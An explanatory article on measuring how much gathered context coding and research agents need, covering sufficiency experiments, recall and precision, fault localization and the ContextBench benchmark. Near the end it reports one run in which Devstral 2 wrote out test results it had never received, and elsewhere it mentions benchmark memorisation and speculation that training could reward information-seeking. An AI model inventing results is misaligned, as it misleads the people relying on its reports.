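# Measuring how much of an agent's gathered context a task actually requires

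## What it means for a task to require context

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by repeatedly calling tools to read files, search code, make edits and run tests. It sees the result of each call before choosing the next. A research agent does the same with web searches and pages. An agent's gathered context is everything from the repository or the web that these calls show it during a run, which is often far more than the finished fix or answer seems to use. To estimate how much of this context the task required, researchers compare it with the code that a correct fix changed, code that people marked as needed, or what successful runs read. They also remove material and check whether the agent still succeeds. These methods can give very different numbers for the same run, partly because "required" has more than one meaning.

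How much context a task requires matters for cost, accuracy and training. Processing text costs money roughly in proportion to its length. Jia, Barr and Mechtaev (2026), in *Compressing Code Context for LLM-based Issue Resolution*, cut the code that three models received to about a sixth of its length. Total use of tokens, the word fragments that models process, fell by 52 to 71 percent, and all three models fixed somewhat more issues than before. Extra context can also reduce accuracy. In *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026), it made repair worse in 61 of 177 comparisons. The worry about training is more speculative. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for runs that succeed, so if reading carries no penalty, the model might learn to seek more information than its tasks need. Some writers on AI safety expect this habit in capable agents with almost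 any goal. Reinforcement learning is common for this kind of work, and Jiang, Lo and Liu (2025), in *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models*, count it in 24 of 39 representative models, but that is not evidence that it has this effect.

### How an agent gathers context

Most research on coding agents concerns issue resolution, in which a system receives a project's repository and a plain-language description of a bug or a wanted feature, and produces a patch, a set of changes to the repository's files. The resolve rate is the share of tasks whose patch passes the benchmark's tests. A scaffold is the software that supplies the model's tools, prompts and memory. Jiang and colleagues distinguish pipelines, in which human designers fix the order of the steps, from agents, in which the model chooses each action based on the result of the last one and so decides how much to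 read.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as printing a file. If it requests a call, the scaffold runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a call, possibly after hundreds of calls. The prompt grows with each call, up to the limit of the model's context window, the number of tokens it can handle at once.

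Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives an example of such a loop, in which a user asks for a fix to some failing tests. The agent might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them and run the tests again. Four of those six steps come before the first edit. The run's trajectory is the record of all the steps and what each returned, and most measures of what an agent reads start from it.

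Research agents differ in their tools. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce the set to three actions: a search, which returns titles, addresses and short snippets; a fetch, which returns the content of one page; and a stop. *OpenResearcher* (2026) adds a tool for finding a passage inside an open page. Deep search, as Yu and colleagues use the term, produces an answer that takes several steps to look up, while deep research produces a long report. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes deep research as a cycle of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing.

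Required context is harder to measure for research tasks than for coding tasks. Research tasks have no patch showing which sources mattered, no fixed list of files, and no test suite to check whether the author of a report had read enough. An agent may also need to open a page that repeats another in order to check the sources against each other. Yu and colleagues count it as an error when an agent leaves a conflict between sources unreconciled.

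### An invented example

Suppose a user reports that a calendar program exports events at the wrong hour. An agent opens 10 files, sees 1,200 distinct lines, and writes a patch that changes 2 of the files. The project's developers fixed the bug in the same 2 files. A benchmark uses their accepted change, called the gold patch, as the reference solution. The places the gold patch changes are its edit locations.

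Writing the fix requires knowing that a helper function in a third file returns times in UTC, not local time. An annotator who studies the gold patch therefore marks 120 lines as needed, spread across the 2 edited files and the helper's file. These lines are the reference context, which many papers call "gold context". The agent saw 90 of them. It also happened to open a test file that checks the helper's output, which also shows that the helper returns UTC times.

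The agent had the whole repository available, its actions displayed 1,200 lines, and it may have kept only some of those until it wrote the patch. A subagent, which is a second agent that does part of the work in its own context window, returns only a summary of what it read. When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, the scaffold compacts it, replacing the history with something shorter. Anthropic states that Claude Code's summary keeps the user's requests and key code snippets but may lose detailed instructions from early on. In Codex, according to Bolin, the compacted history includes an encrypted item that carries over the model's understanding of the conversation. A researcher with the full trajectory can therefore count what the agent saw but may be unable to read everything it kept.

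Establishing what the agent used is even harder. Yu and colleagues use the term "observation neglect" for cases where a search displays relevant evidence and the agent fails to take it into account. Conversely, a file can contribute without leaving any trace in the patch, as when an agent reads it, correctly concludes that the bug lies elsewhere and moves on.

### Sufficient, necessary and minimal context

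Jia and colleagues define need by experiment. Their definition involves a task, a model to solve it, and a pool of material divided into units such as files or functions. A subset of the pool is a sufficient context if the model can write a patch that passes the tests while seeing nothing else from the pool. In their set-up, the model also receives the issue text and the location of the fault. A sufficient context is minimal if it stops being sufficient no matter which unit is removed. A unit is strictly necessary if every sufficient context contains it.

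In the calendar example, counting by file, the 2 edited files make a minimal context when combined with either the helper's file or the test file. Only the edited files are necessary. The fact about UTC is also necessary, but the agent can find it in either of the other two files. Jia and colleagues make the same point with two alternative helper functions, each of which is enough for a correct patch. This matters for ablation experiments, which remove one part of the input and measure what changes. The agent can still make the fix when only the helper's file or only the test file is removed, so an experimenter who tested only these single removals would wrongly conclude that the agent needed neither file.

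A context is minimal if removing any one unit makes it insufficient, but a smaller sufficient context may still exist. Finding the smallest one would in principle require trying every subset. Ten files have 1,024 subsets, and the contexts that Jia and colleagues reduced, which averaged about 50 code segments, have more than 10^15. Checking that a context is minimal takes only one trial per remaining unit, though each trial means generating patches and running tests. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) draws the same distinction between minimal and smallest for patches, and the weaknesses it lists also apply to context. The result depends on the choice of units, and if the tests miss a case, a context that leads to a faulty patch can still be judged sufficient.

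Adding material to a sufficient context may make it insufficient, because irrelevant code can mislead a model. A model given all 1,200 of the agent's lines could fail at a task it would have completed with only 120 of them.

A model may also succeed on one attempt and fail on the next with an identical prompt. Sam-Bodden (2026), in *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, ran the same 70 tasks twice with the model's randomness setting at zero, and 6 of the outcomes changed. Researchers therefore have to choose how often a model must succeed with a context for that context to count as sufficient. Jia and colleagues require at least half of several patches to pass, while *CONTEXTBENCH* (2026), whose reference contexts come from human annotators, requires only one pass in five attempts. If a model succeeds with some context 20 percent of the time, five attempts will meet the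 one-pass threshold in about 67 percent of trials, and the half threshold, which takes three passes, in about 6 percent.

### Recall, precision and F1

Experiments of this kind are expensive, so many studies compare the gathered context with a reference context and count the overlap. Write G for the set of units the agent gathered and R for the set in the reference context. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|G \cap R|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|G \cap R|}{|G|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

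Recall is the share of the reference context that the agent found. Precision is the share of what it gathered that belongs to the reference context. F1, their harmonic mean, lies closer to the lower of the two. For the calendar example:

| Unit | Gathered | In reference | In both | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 10 | 3 | 3 | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.46 |
| Lines | 1,200 | 120 | 90 | 0.075 | 0.75 | 0.14 |

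The remaining 7 files (1,110 lines) are surplus reading, meaning gathered material that the chosen measure does not count as needed. Calling it surplus does not imply that reading it was a waste. The test file is surplus here, but an agent that read it instead of the helper's file would have written the same fix, with a file recall of 0.67.

F1 weights precision and recall equally, which seems hard to justify for coding. One missing definition can make a patch fail, while an unneeded one uses some tokens and perhaps distracts the agent a little. When Jia and colleagues trained a small model to discard unneeded code, they penalized dropping a needed segment more heavily than keeping a redundant one.

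### Need depends on the solver, the unit and the moment

The agent in the example never saw 30 of the 120 reference lines. If its patch still passes, it didn't need to see them, perhaps because it already knew or could guess what they contained. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested how much such knowledge matters by disguising familiar repositories. Their system renames a project's own files, classes and functions, reorders definitions and rewrites some of the code near the bug without changing what the program does. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from popular Python projects. Disguising the repositories raised the average number of actions from 11 to 20 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 46 to 100 for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. More than 80 percent of the additional actions were exploration: navigating, searching, reading and probing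 the code. On one issue in the web framework Django, the agent took 37 actions in the familiar repository and 217 in the disguised one, and produced the same patch both times.

The disguised code may also be harder to read, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.4-mini on 110 issues that appeared after the model's release. The disguise raised the number of actions by 8 percent on these issues, compared with 76 percent on the older benchmark. This suggests that memory is a large part of the explanation, although the model solved only 17 percent of the newer issues with or without the disguise, so the two sets of tasks are not closely comparable. More direct evidence comes from asking models about the older benchmark's tasks before they had seen any repository files. Given a task's identifier and pieces of the issue text, every model showed signs of remembering more than 65 percent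 of the tasks and could reproduce specifics of the patch or the tests for more than 18 percent.

For some solvers, a sufficient context can be very small. Jia and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 resolved 266 of the 500 Verified issues with all the supporting code that a retrieval system had collected, and 262 with only the issue text and the fault location. It may have solved some of those 262 from memory. A minimal context therefore depends on both the task and the solver, and one derived with a model that is weaker or knows less may be larger than a stronger model needs.

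Precision also depends on the unit of measurement. The run in the calendar example has a precision of 0.30 by file but 0.075 by line, because each file the agent needed also contains lines it didn't need. *CONTEXTBENCH* reports a similar drop in real runs of a simple agent using GPT-5, from an average precision of 0.71 by file to 0.30 by line. Finer units are not automatically better, though. A patch has to quote the existing code exactly, so a prompt can preserve the relevant facts and still fail if some of the wording is missing. *Skip the Compressor* (2026) compared ways of filling the same token budget on 300 issues and found that a few whole files led to more fixes than a larger selection with tokens pruned out, partly because pruning had altered text the patches needed to quote.

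Finally, how much context a task requires depends on whether one judges it before or after the search. Sam-Bodden separates finding the place to edit from making the edit. In an oracle condition, the solver receives information taken from the reference solution. Here the model gets the files that the gold patch changed, so it does not have to search for them. Supplying those files whole used about 94,000 context tokens per resolved issue, and supplying little more than the code to be edited used about 19,000. But the shorter version also reveals where in each file to make the change, and the model had a single attempt in which it could not run tests or read further. The lower figure is an estimate of the context needed to make an edit once its location is known.

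An agent that starts from a bug report has no such help. In the calendar example, 6 of the 10 files lie outside both minimal contexts. One of them might hold the time-zone settings, where the fault could easily have been, and the agent could rule that out only by opening the file. Before the search, whether a file is worth opening depends on how likely it is to change what the agent does next, which decision theorists call the value of information. Recall and precision don't measure this value because both take the reference context as given. A file that the agent sensibly ruled out lowers precision exactly as much as an equally long one that it had no reason to open.

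## Edit locations and fault-localization accuracy

The easiest way to estimate required context is to list the places a task's gold patch changes and check whether the agent found them. Benchmarks built from real repositories already include a gold patch for every task, so a script can extract the edit locations without annotators or further model runs. Researchers call finding these places fault localization, and they were scoring it long before coding agents existed.

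Studies differ in what the script compares with the edit locations. A localizer searches a repository and outputs a ranked list of suspected locations, without writing a fix. An agent that writes a fix leaves a trajectory and a patch. Only the trajectory records gathered context, yet most published scores come from ranked lists. These records can disagree. In *SHERLOC*, Tamoyan, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) examined 55 tasks on which their localizer named no correct file. In 22 of them, it had explored the right area, often opening the correct file, but then named a different one. Those 22 count as misses, although the gathered context often included the correct file.

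### Scoring a ranked list

Write $E$ for the set of edit locations and $P_k$ for the first $k$ entries of the list. Then

$$\text{recall@}k = \frac{|P_k \cap E|}{|E|}, \qquad \text{reciprocal rank} = \frac{1}{r},$$

where $r$ is the rank of the first correct entry. The reciprocal rank is zero if the list contains no correct entry, and its average over all tasks is the mean reciprocal rank.

Top-k accuracy is the share of tasks on which the first $k$ entries succeed, but papers define success differently. *CoSIL* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) requires at least one edit location to be among the first $k$ entries, while *LocAgent* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) requires all edit locations to be among them.

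In the calendar example, suppose a localizer returns five files in this order: the time-zone settings, the exporter, the test file, the event model and the helper's file. The gold patch changes the exporter and the event model.

| Entries counted | At least one edited file | All edited files | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 1 | no | no | 0 | 0 |
| First 3 | yes | no | 0.5 | 0.33 |
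| First 5 | yes | yes | 1.0 | 0.40 |

The reciprocal rank is 1/2. With three entries, the list succeeds under the CoSIL rule and fails under the LocAgent rule, so the two papers' scores are not comparable even when both are labeled "top 3". The list also gets no credit for the helper's file or the test file, although the fix requires one of them. Deleting both would raise precision from 0.40 to 0.67 and leave recall at 1.0.

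Ranking metrics were a reasonable choice for tools that give a programmer a list. Jiang, Ren and colleagues stop at five entries because, according to earlier research they cite, about 74 percent of developers look no further. Even for people, these metrics are a crude model, since *How do Execution Features Improve Statistical Fault Localization?* (2026) points out that no developer really inspects locations in order and stops at the fault. For an agent, the order in which it opened files could serve as the ranking. The reciprocal rank would then measure how soon it reached an edited file, but the score would be the same whether it read 2 more files afterwards or 200.

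### From bug reports to oracle retrieval

Early localizers used either bug reports or tests. BugLocator, from 2012, treated the text of a bug report as a search query and ranked source files by their similarity to it, also drawing on earlier bug reports. Spectrum-based methods record which code each test executes and assign more suspicion to code associated with failing tests. The standard collection for test-based methods is Defects4J, a set of real Java bugs, each with the program before and after the fix and tests that expose the fault. The code changed by the fix is treated as the correct location. The current version of Defects4J, which Shi, Yang and Chen (2026) use in *From Finding to Fixing*, has 854 bugs.

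*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of answer key to test language models. It contains 2,294 issues from 12 Python projects, which average 438,000 lines of code. The gold patches change an average of 1.7 files, 3.0 functions and 32.8 lines. The models in these first experiments could not search a repository themselves, so the experimenters chose files for them in two ways. BM25, a standard method, ranks documents by the words they share with a query. "Oracle" retrieval supplied exactly the files that the gold patch edited.

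Claude 2, the best model in the main experiment, resolved 1.96 percent of the issues with BM25 and 4.8 percent with oracle retrieval. It resolved 5.9 percent when the experimenters cut the oracle files down to the changed lines and 15 lines on either side. These rates are now out of date. Jiang and colleagues report in their survey that agents built on Claude Fable 5 score 80.3 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark they describe as challenging.

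In the 2023 paper, BM25 with a limit of 27,000 tokens retrieved every edited file for about 40 percent of the issues and none for almost half. Raising the limit from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens increased average recall of the edited files from 30 to 51 percent, but Claude 2's resolve rate fell from 1.96 to 1.22 percent, so better recall did not make the context more useful. Jimenez and colleagues also warned that the edited files may not include everything needed to understand how the code will behave.

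### Current scores

The table below gives recent results on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Lite (a 300-task subset of the original benchmark), and Loc-Bench, which Chen, Tang and colleagues built from more recent issues. *IssueExec* (2026) describes a localizer that uses the issue to find related tests, then uses those tests to find the code.

| Localizer and model | Tasks | Rule | Files (%) | Functions (%) |
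|---|---|---|---|---|
| LocAgent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Lite | all edit locations in first 5 | 94.2 | 73.4 |
| LocAgent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Loc-Bench | all in first 5 files or first 10 functions | 83.4 | 59.3 |
| CoSIL, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Verified | at least one in first 5 | 86.4 | 65.0 |
| CoSIL, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Verified | first entry correct | 64.0 | 44.6 |
| IssueExec, GPT-4o | Lite | recall@1 | 70.1 | 41.1 |
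| SHERLOC, Qwen3-235B | Verified | recall@1 | 81.3 | not reported |

The rules and models differ too much to rank the systems. In every row with both figures, localizers find functions less reliably than files, usually by 20 points or more. Scores also depend heavily on the kind of issue. *MM-IssueLoc* (2026) tested issues that include images, such as screenshots of a faulty display, and found that the best system placed a correct file among its first five on only 39 percent of tasks.

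Most of the models in the table are now old. Shi and colleagues reran LocAgent, CoSIL and a third localizer, OrcaLoca, with three models from 2026, and the top-ranked location was correct on 57 to 72 percent of Verified tasks. They also found that ordinary repair agents, working without a localizer, opened at least one file changed by the gold patch in 96.6 to 99.4 percent of runs, depending on the model, and first did so within five steps on average. Checking whether an agent finds a correct file is therefore of little use on this benchmark, since nearly every agent does.

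Giving the agents the localizers' lists got them to the right file sooner but didn't help them fix more bugs. Across SWE-bench Verified and Defects4J, the resolve rate fell in 17 of 18 comparisons, by at most 4.45 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

A high score also doesn't show that the agent had to read anything to achieve it. Tamoyan and colleagues took away the repository and the search tools, masked the file paths in the issue text, and asked the model to name the files. Its recall was still 58 percent, against 81 percent for the full system. Recall under masking was above 85 percent for the popular libraries requests and scikit-learn, and 33 percent for the less common pylint and seaborn. The researchers attribute this mainly to familiarity with well-known projects. A model that can already name the file may still need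 to open it to make the edit, but it can skip much of the searching beforehand.

### The right file and the wrong lines

Opening a 2,000-line file at the wrong place still counts as a file-level hit. To measure the difference, Tamoyan and colleagues divided each gold patch into chunks of edited lines and counted a chunk as covered only if it lay entirely within a line range the localizer returned. SHERLOC covered 41 percent of the chunks on Verified, about half its file-level recall.

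Under this rule, a range that omits even one edited line scores zero, and a localizer can raise its score by naming longer ranges. The same system running on DeepSeek-V3 covered 54 percent of chunks, but where it succeeded, the edited chunk made up only 14.5 percent of the named range on average, compared with 36 percent for the original model. Tamoyan and colleagues call this share tightness. It is one of the few localization metrics that penalize naming too much code.

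Line coverage seems to carry information that file scores lack. On the 371 tasks where SHERLOC named exactly the right files, repair agents given its output resolved 82.5 percent of those where it had covered every edited chunk and 59.9 percent of the rest. Part of that gap may exist because bugs that are easy to locate are also easy to fix.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Explore*, found an even wider gap between file coverage and line coverage. They based their reference context on the code that successful runs read, and asked five general coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, for the five most relevant regions of code for each issue. The agents' regions touched 64 to 68 percent of the reference files but contained only 14 to 19 percent of the reference lines. LocAgent and CoSIL both touched 54 percent of the files, but LocAgent returned 19 percent of the reference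 lines and CoSIL 79 percent.

### Needed code that the patch leaves unchanged

Edit locations are a weak estimate of need mainly because programmers read more than they change. In SWE-Explore's 848 tasks, the gold patch modifies an average of 1.4 files, while the reference context contains 4.3. The patch therefore leaves at least 2.9 of those 4.3 files, about two thirds, unchanged. The average of 4.3 may be somewhat high, because successful runs can read the same file without any of them needing it. But it would have to be about three times too high for edit locations to include every file needed.

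In the calendar example, counting only the edited files as needed lowers the agent's file precision for the same run from 0.30 to 0.20, because the helper's file now counts as surplus. Line precision falls proportionally more, from 0.075 to 0.01, if the gold patch changes 12 lines and the agent saw all of them.

An agent can also score well against the same answer key by reading too little. Suppose a second agent opens just the two edited files, never learns that the helper returns UTC times, and writes a patch that shifts every event by the wrong number of hours. Its file recall and precision are both 1.0, while the first agent, which fixed the bug, has a precision of 0.20.

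### Fixes in other places and fixes that add code

A gold patch may be only one of many valid solutions. When one function passes a bad value to another, the bug can often be fixed in either function. If a localizer ranks first an equally valid location that the gold patch doesn't change, it gets the same score as a localizer that is wrong. *How do Execution Features Improve Statistical Fault Localization?* calls this error single-patch bias. *Agentless* (2024) compared the locations changed by submitted patches with those in the gold patch, and therefore described the match as an approximate measure. Shi and colleagues also found that edit locations from a single gold patch do not fully capture where successful agents make their fixes.

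The size of the problem is uncertain. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of distributed-systems bugs, includes an audit of 20 diagnoses that had scored zero. Four were plausible alternatives to the reference, and the other 16 were incorrect or left out part of the cause. If that ratio held elsewhere, most misses would be real, but 20 cases from one specialized domain are weak evidence that it does.

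Accepting any location that a test-passing patch edits is an imperfect remedy, because some bad patches pass the tests. *Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from Django in which the gold patch updates two functions, `escape()` and `urlize()`, to keep them consistent. A patch from the agent Trae updates only `escape()` and passes every test, because none of them exercises the affected path through `urlize()`. Anyone who accepted this patch as valid would wrongly conclude that the task doesn't require `urlize()`.

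The problem goes beyond this one case. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) summarizes an audit of 877 patches for Verified tasks that had passed the benchmark's check. Running all the developers' available tests showed that 68 were incorrect, and newly generated tests found 260 that behaved differently from the gold patch. Reviewers studied 77 of those 260, judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

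Some patches mostly add code, so there may be no existing function to find. *RGFL* (2026) describes a Django fix that adds a new method, `get_group_by_cols`, to an existing file. Localization for this fix can be scored by file but not by function. On Lite, 26 of the 300 tasks have gold patches that change no existing function or class, and several studies, including *LocAgent*, report function scores on only the other 274. Loc-Bench excludes patches that modify more than five Python files or more than ten functions. Published function scores thus omit tasks that only add code and some of the largest changes. To write a new method well, an agent might need to read similar methods, the code that will call it, and the project's conventions, but a gold patch does not record that reading.

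### Missed targets and surplus reading

Edit locations are most useful for explaining failures. If an agent's patch fails the tests and the agent never opened one of the files changed in the reference fix, it probably missed something the task required. But the patch may have failed for another reason, or a fix elsewhere may have been possible, so a careful researcher would read the patch before blaming the search. A missed edit location is weaker evidence of missing context when the patch passes, because the agent may have found another valid fix or the tests may have been too weak to catch a partial one.

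The measure is much less useful for deciding whether an agent read too much. Recall cannot fall as an agent opens more files. Precision does fall, but partly because of simple arithmetic. In *SWE-Tester* (2026), BM25's recall of the edited source files rose from 43.6 percent with one file retrieved to 87.7 percent with 30, while precision dropped from 39.6 to 3.4 percent. When a patch edits a single file, a list of 30 files cannot have a precision above 3.3 percent, however useful the other 29 are.

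Whether an agent appears to read too much can depend on the reference used. In the runs without a localizer that Shi and colleagues recorded on Verified, the agents inspected an average of 2.0 to 3.7 production files before their first edit. The gold patch changes only one file in 429 of the 500 tasks, so by that standard the agents read two to four times as many files as they needed. Compared with SWE-Explore's average of 4.3 reference files, they seem to have read slightly too few. Neither comparison is exact, because SWE-Explore's average comes from a different set of tasks and the agents' counts omit any files they opened after the first edit.

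*Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) avoids part of this problem by counting a file as relevant if the agent needs to read it next, whether or not the agent will edit it. It still treats the share of context outside the reference only as a diagnostic, because a useful file that nobody had judged would count as waste.

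## Required context marked by human annotators

Edit locations miss the code that a programmer has to read but doesn't need to change. Experts can mark this code by hand. ContextBench, released in February 2026, contains 1,136 issue-resolution tasks from 66 repositories in eight programming languages, with a hand-marked reference context for each task.

These reference contexts average 4 files, 20 blocks and 460 lines per task, where a block is a definition such as a function or a class. The file count is close to the 4.3 that SWE-Explore derived from successful runs on other tasks. The C tasks average 916 lines and the Python tasks 225. By comparison, the gold patches in the original SWE-bench, whose tasks are all in Python, change an average of 33 lines. The two sets of tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a fix can require reading several times as much code as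 it changes.

### Tracing outward from the gold patch

The researchers built ContextBench from about 4,400 tasks in existing benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates left about 3,100. They then dropped tasks that most models solve, tasks on which strong and weak models score alike, and tasks that need little context, typically those with fewer than four separate pieces of code in the reference. About 1,500 remained. This selection limits what the benchmark can show about excessive reading, because it leaves out most one-function bugs, and an agent that opens 30 files to fix one of those is the clearest candidate for over-reading.

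An annotator works with the issue, the gold patch and a code browser that jumps from a name to its definition. The annotator follows dependencies outward from the changed lines and marks only the code that the fix strictly requires. Annotators do not see each other's markings. One task takes 40 minutes on average and up to an hour and a half, so one pass over the benchmark takes roughly 760 hours of expert work. The researchers capped the time for very large repositories.

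In the calendar example, this tracing leads to the helper function but not to the time-zone settings, because anyone who has the gold patch already knows the fault is elsewhere. The reference context therefore includes what a programmer needs to make a known fix, but omits most of what they might examine while looking for it.

The researchers then test whether the marked code is sufficient. GPT-5 receives that code with no access to the rest of the repository and writes five separate patches. If at least one passes the task's full test suite, the code counts as sufficient. A second annotator trims parts that look clearly redundant, and the trimmed version must still be sufficient.

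ContextBench defines a reference context as one that has passed, so if a context fails all five attempts, either someone extends it until it passes or the task is dropped. The final manual review kept only tasks with complete and precise annotations, reducing the pool from about 1,500 to 1,136.

Both remedies can distort the benchmark, because GPT-5 may fail to write a fix even when the context contains everything it needs. The researchers think missing information is the more likely cause when such a capable model fails. When they are wrong, extending the context adds code that the task didn't require, and dropping the task biases the benchmark towards bugs that GPT-5 can fix.

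### What the agent saw and what it declared

ContextBench keeps two records of an agent's context, the first of which is a log of the code that each step displayed. ContextBench's *Agent Trajectory Extractors* describes how software reconstructs this log from trajectories. For mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold that gives the model a command line, the software looks for common commands that print or search files, such as `cat` and `grep`. Code that reached the model another way, such as through a short script or an error trace, could go uncounted. For SWE-agent, which has a dedicated file viewer, the software counts only views that specify a line range. When a trajectory doesn't give line numbers, the documentation suggests either counting the whole file, which overstates how much the agent read, or skipping the step, which understates it.

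The second record is the agent's own list of files and line ranges, which the scaffold requests when the agent tries to submit its patch. The instruction in mini-SWE-agent covers only the code the agent examined to create the patch, excluding tests and documentation, while the one in SWE-agent covers all the source files and line ranges examined, again excluding tests. An agent that follows the SWE-agent instruction will produce a longer list and score lower on precision, even if it read exactly the same code.

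The published formulas for recall and precision use the context the agent declares, although ContextBench's *Evaluation Pipeline* describes the scored files as those the agent viewed. If the published results are based on declared context, they probably understate how much unnecessary context agents read, because an agent can open 30 files and declare 3.

### Coverage, redundancy and evidence drop

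Three further measures use the log. Write $C_t$ for the code displayed at step $t$, $A_t$ for everything displayed up to and including that step, $R$ for the reference context, and $D$ for the declared context. For a run with $T$ reading steps,

$$\text{coverage over time} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{|A_t \cap R|}{|R|},$$

$$\text{redundancy} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\frac{|C_t \cap A_{t-1}|}{|C_t|}, \qquad \text{evidence drop} = 1 - \frac{|D \cap R|}{|A_T \cap R|}.$$

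Coverage over time is the agent's average recall across its steps, so it is higher when the agent finds the reference code early. Redundancy is the average share of each step's code that the agent had already seen. Evidence drop is the share of the reference code that the agent saw but left out of its declaration.

Suppose the calendar agent reads its 1,200 distinct lines in three steps and then rereads 100 of them:

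| Step | Lines displayed | Seen before | Reference lines seen so far (of 120) | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0 | 30 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 500 | 0 | 60 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 300 | 0 | 90 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 0.75 |

Coverage over time is 0.56 and redundancy is 0.33. If the agent then declares 200 lines, 60 of which are in the reference, its evidence drop is also 0.33. Its line precision is 0.30 for the declared context and 0.075 for the code it saw.

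ContextBench misleadingly calls coverage over time "efficiency". If the agent repeated step 4 six more times, it would learn nothing new, yet its score would rise from 0.56 to 0.68 because each extra step adds a 0.75 to the average. Reading whole files at once also raises the score, since the formula counts steps and ignores their length.

The redundancy score depends on the averaging method. The formula above gives every step equal weight, while ContextBench's *Metrics* defines redundancy as all reread code divided by all displayed code. By that definition, the calendar run scores 0.08. Rereading can also be sensible, such as when an agent reopens a file to check an edit or because the scaffold has compacted away the earlier output.

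### Results for five scaffolds and four models

The researchers ran GPT-5 in five scaffolds and three other models in mini-SWE-agent, all on a subset of the tasks. Among the scaffolds, Agentless is a fixed pipeline, SWE-agent and OpenHands supply special tools for navigating files, and Prometheus searches a graph of the repository's code. All four models date from 2025, and the project's leaderboard still listed no others in March 2026.

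| Scaffold and model | File recall | File precision | Line recall | Line precision | Resolve rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 47.2 |
| Agentless, GPT-5 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 45.2 |
| SWE-agent, GPT-5 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 49.0 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 49.0 |
| Prometheus, GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 51.2 |
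| mini-SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 53.0 |
| mini-SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 36.4 |
| mini-SWE-agent, Devstral 2 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 40.2 |

From the first five rows, the researchers conclude that elaborate scaffolds do little for context retrieval and may be over-engineered. The simplest scaffold has the best file-level F1, 0.63 against 0.54 for the runner-up, but much of that lead comes from precision, which depends partly on the wording of each scaffold's request for a declaration. Prometheus has the lowest file precision of the five but fixed the most issues. The resolve rates span only six points, so run-to-run noise may account for some of the differences.

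The four models tested in mini-SWE-agent rank in the same order by file recall and by number of issues fixed. However, the two models with the highest line precision fixed the fewest issues. The researchers argue that GPT-5 fixed fewer issues than Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly because it declared more irrelevant code. That may be right, but the two models differ in many other ways, and a comparison of four models cannot separate the effect of reading from general ability.

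The link between missing context and failure is easier to see in individual cases. In one task from the Python library requests, the Prometheus scaffold retrieved two methods of a dictionary class but not the method that constructs it. The agent's patch built the dictionary from a kind of input that, according to the researchers, the constructor did not accept, and 26 tests failed. In a Django task about time zones, OpenHands searched for a function name that exists only in the MySQL code. It fixed only MySQL, although it had seen the parallel SQLite and Oracle folders in a directory listing and had reproduced the bug in SQLite.

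The figures for the reading process cover the same four models:

| Model | Retrieval steps | Lines per step | Cost per task | Coverage over time | Redundancy | Evidence drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.87 | 119 | $0.45 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.38 | 30 | $0.76 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.57 | 26 | $0.38 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Devstral 2 | 22.16 | 12 | $0.91 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

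Devstral 2 took almost four times as many steps as GPT-5 but read fewer lines per task: about 270, compared with about 700 for GPT-5, when steps are multiplied by lines per step. Costs tracked the number of steps, and Devstral 2 was the most expensive of the four models.

By the same rough multiplication, Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw about 430 lines per task and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 200. Only GPT-5 saw more than the 460 lines in the average reference context. The comparison is loose because that average comes from the full benchmark and some of the displayed lines may be repeats. Still, the counts don't suggest that the agents read far too much. On these tasks, missing needed code seems to have been at least as common a problem as reading unneeded code.

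Claude Sonnet 4.5 reread the most code and fixed the most issues, so high redundancy doesn't reliably indicate a bad run. Devstral 2's figures need particular caution. In one run, it wrote out an entire debugging session in a single reply, including test results it had never received. The scaffold rejected the reply because it contained 107 actions. The researchers suspect that Devstral 2 had seen benchmark material in training. The software that builds the log searches for commands in the model's messages, so it could also have counted reads that never happened.

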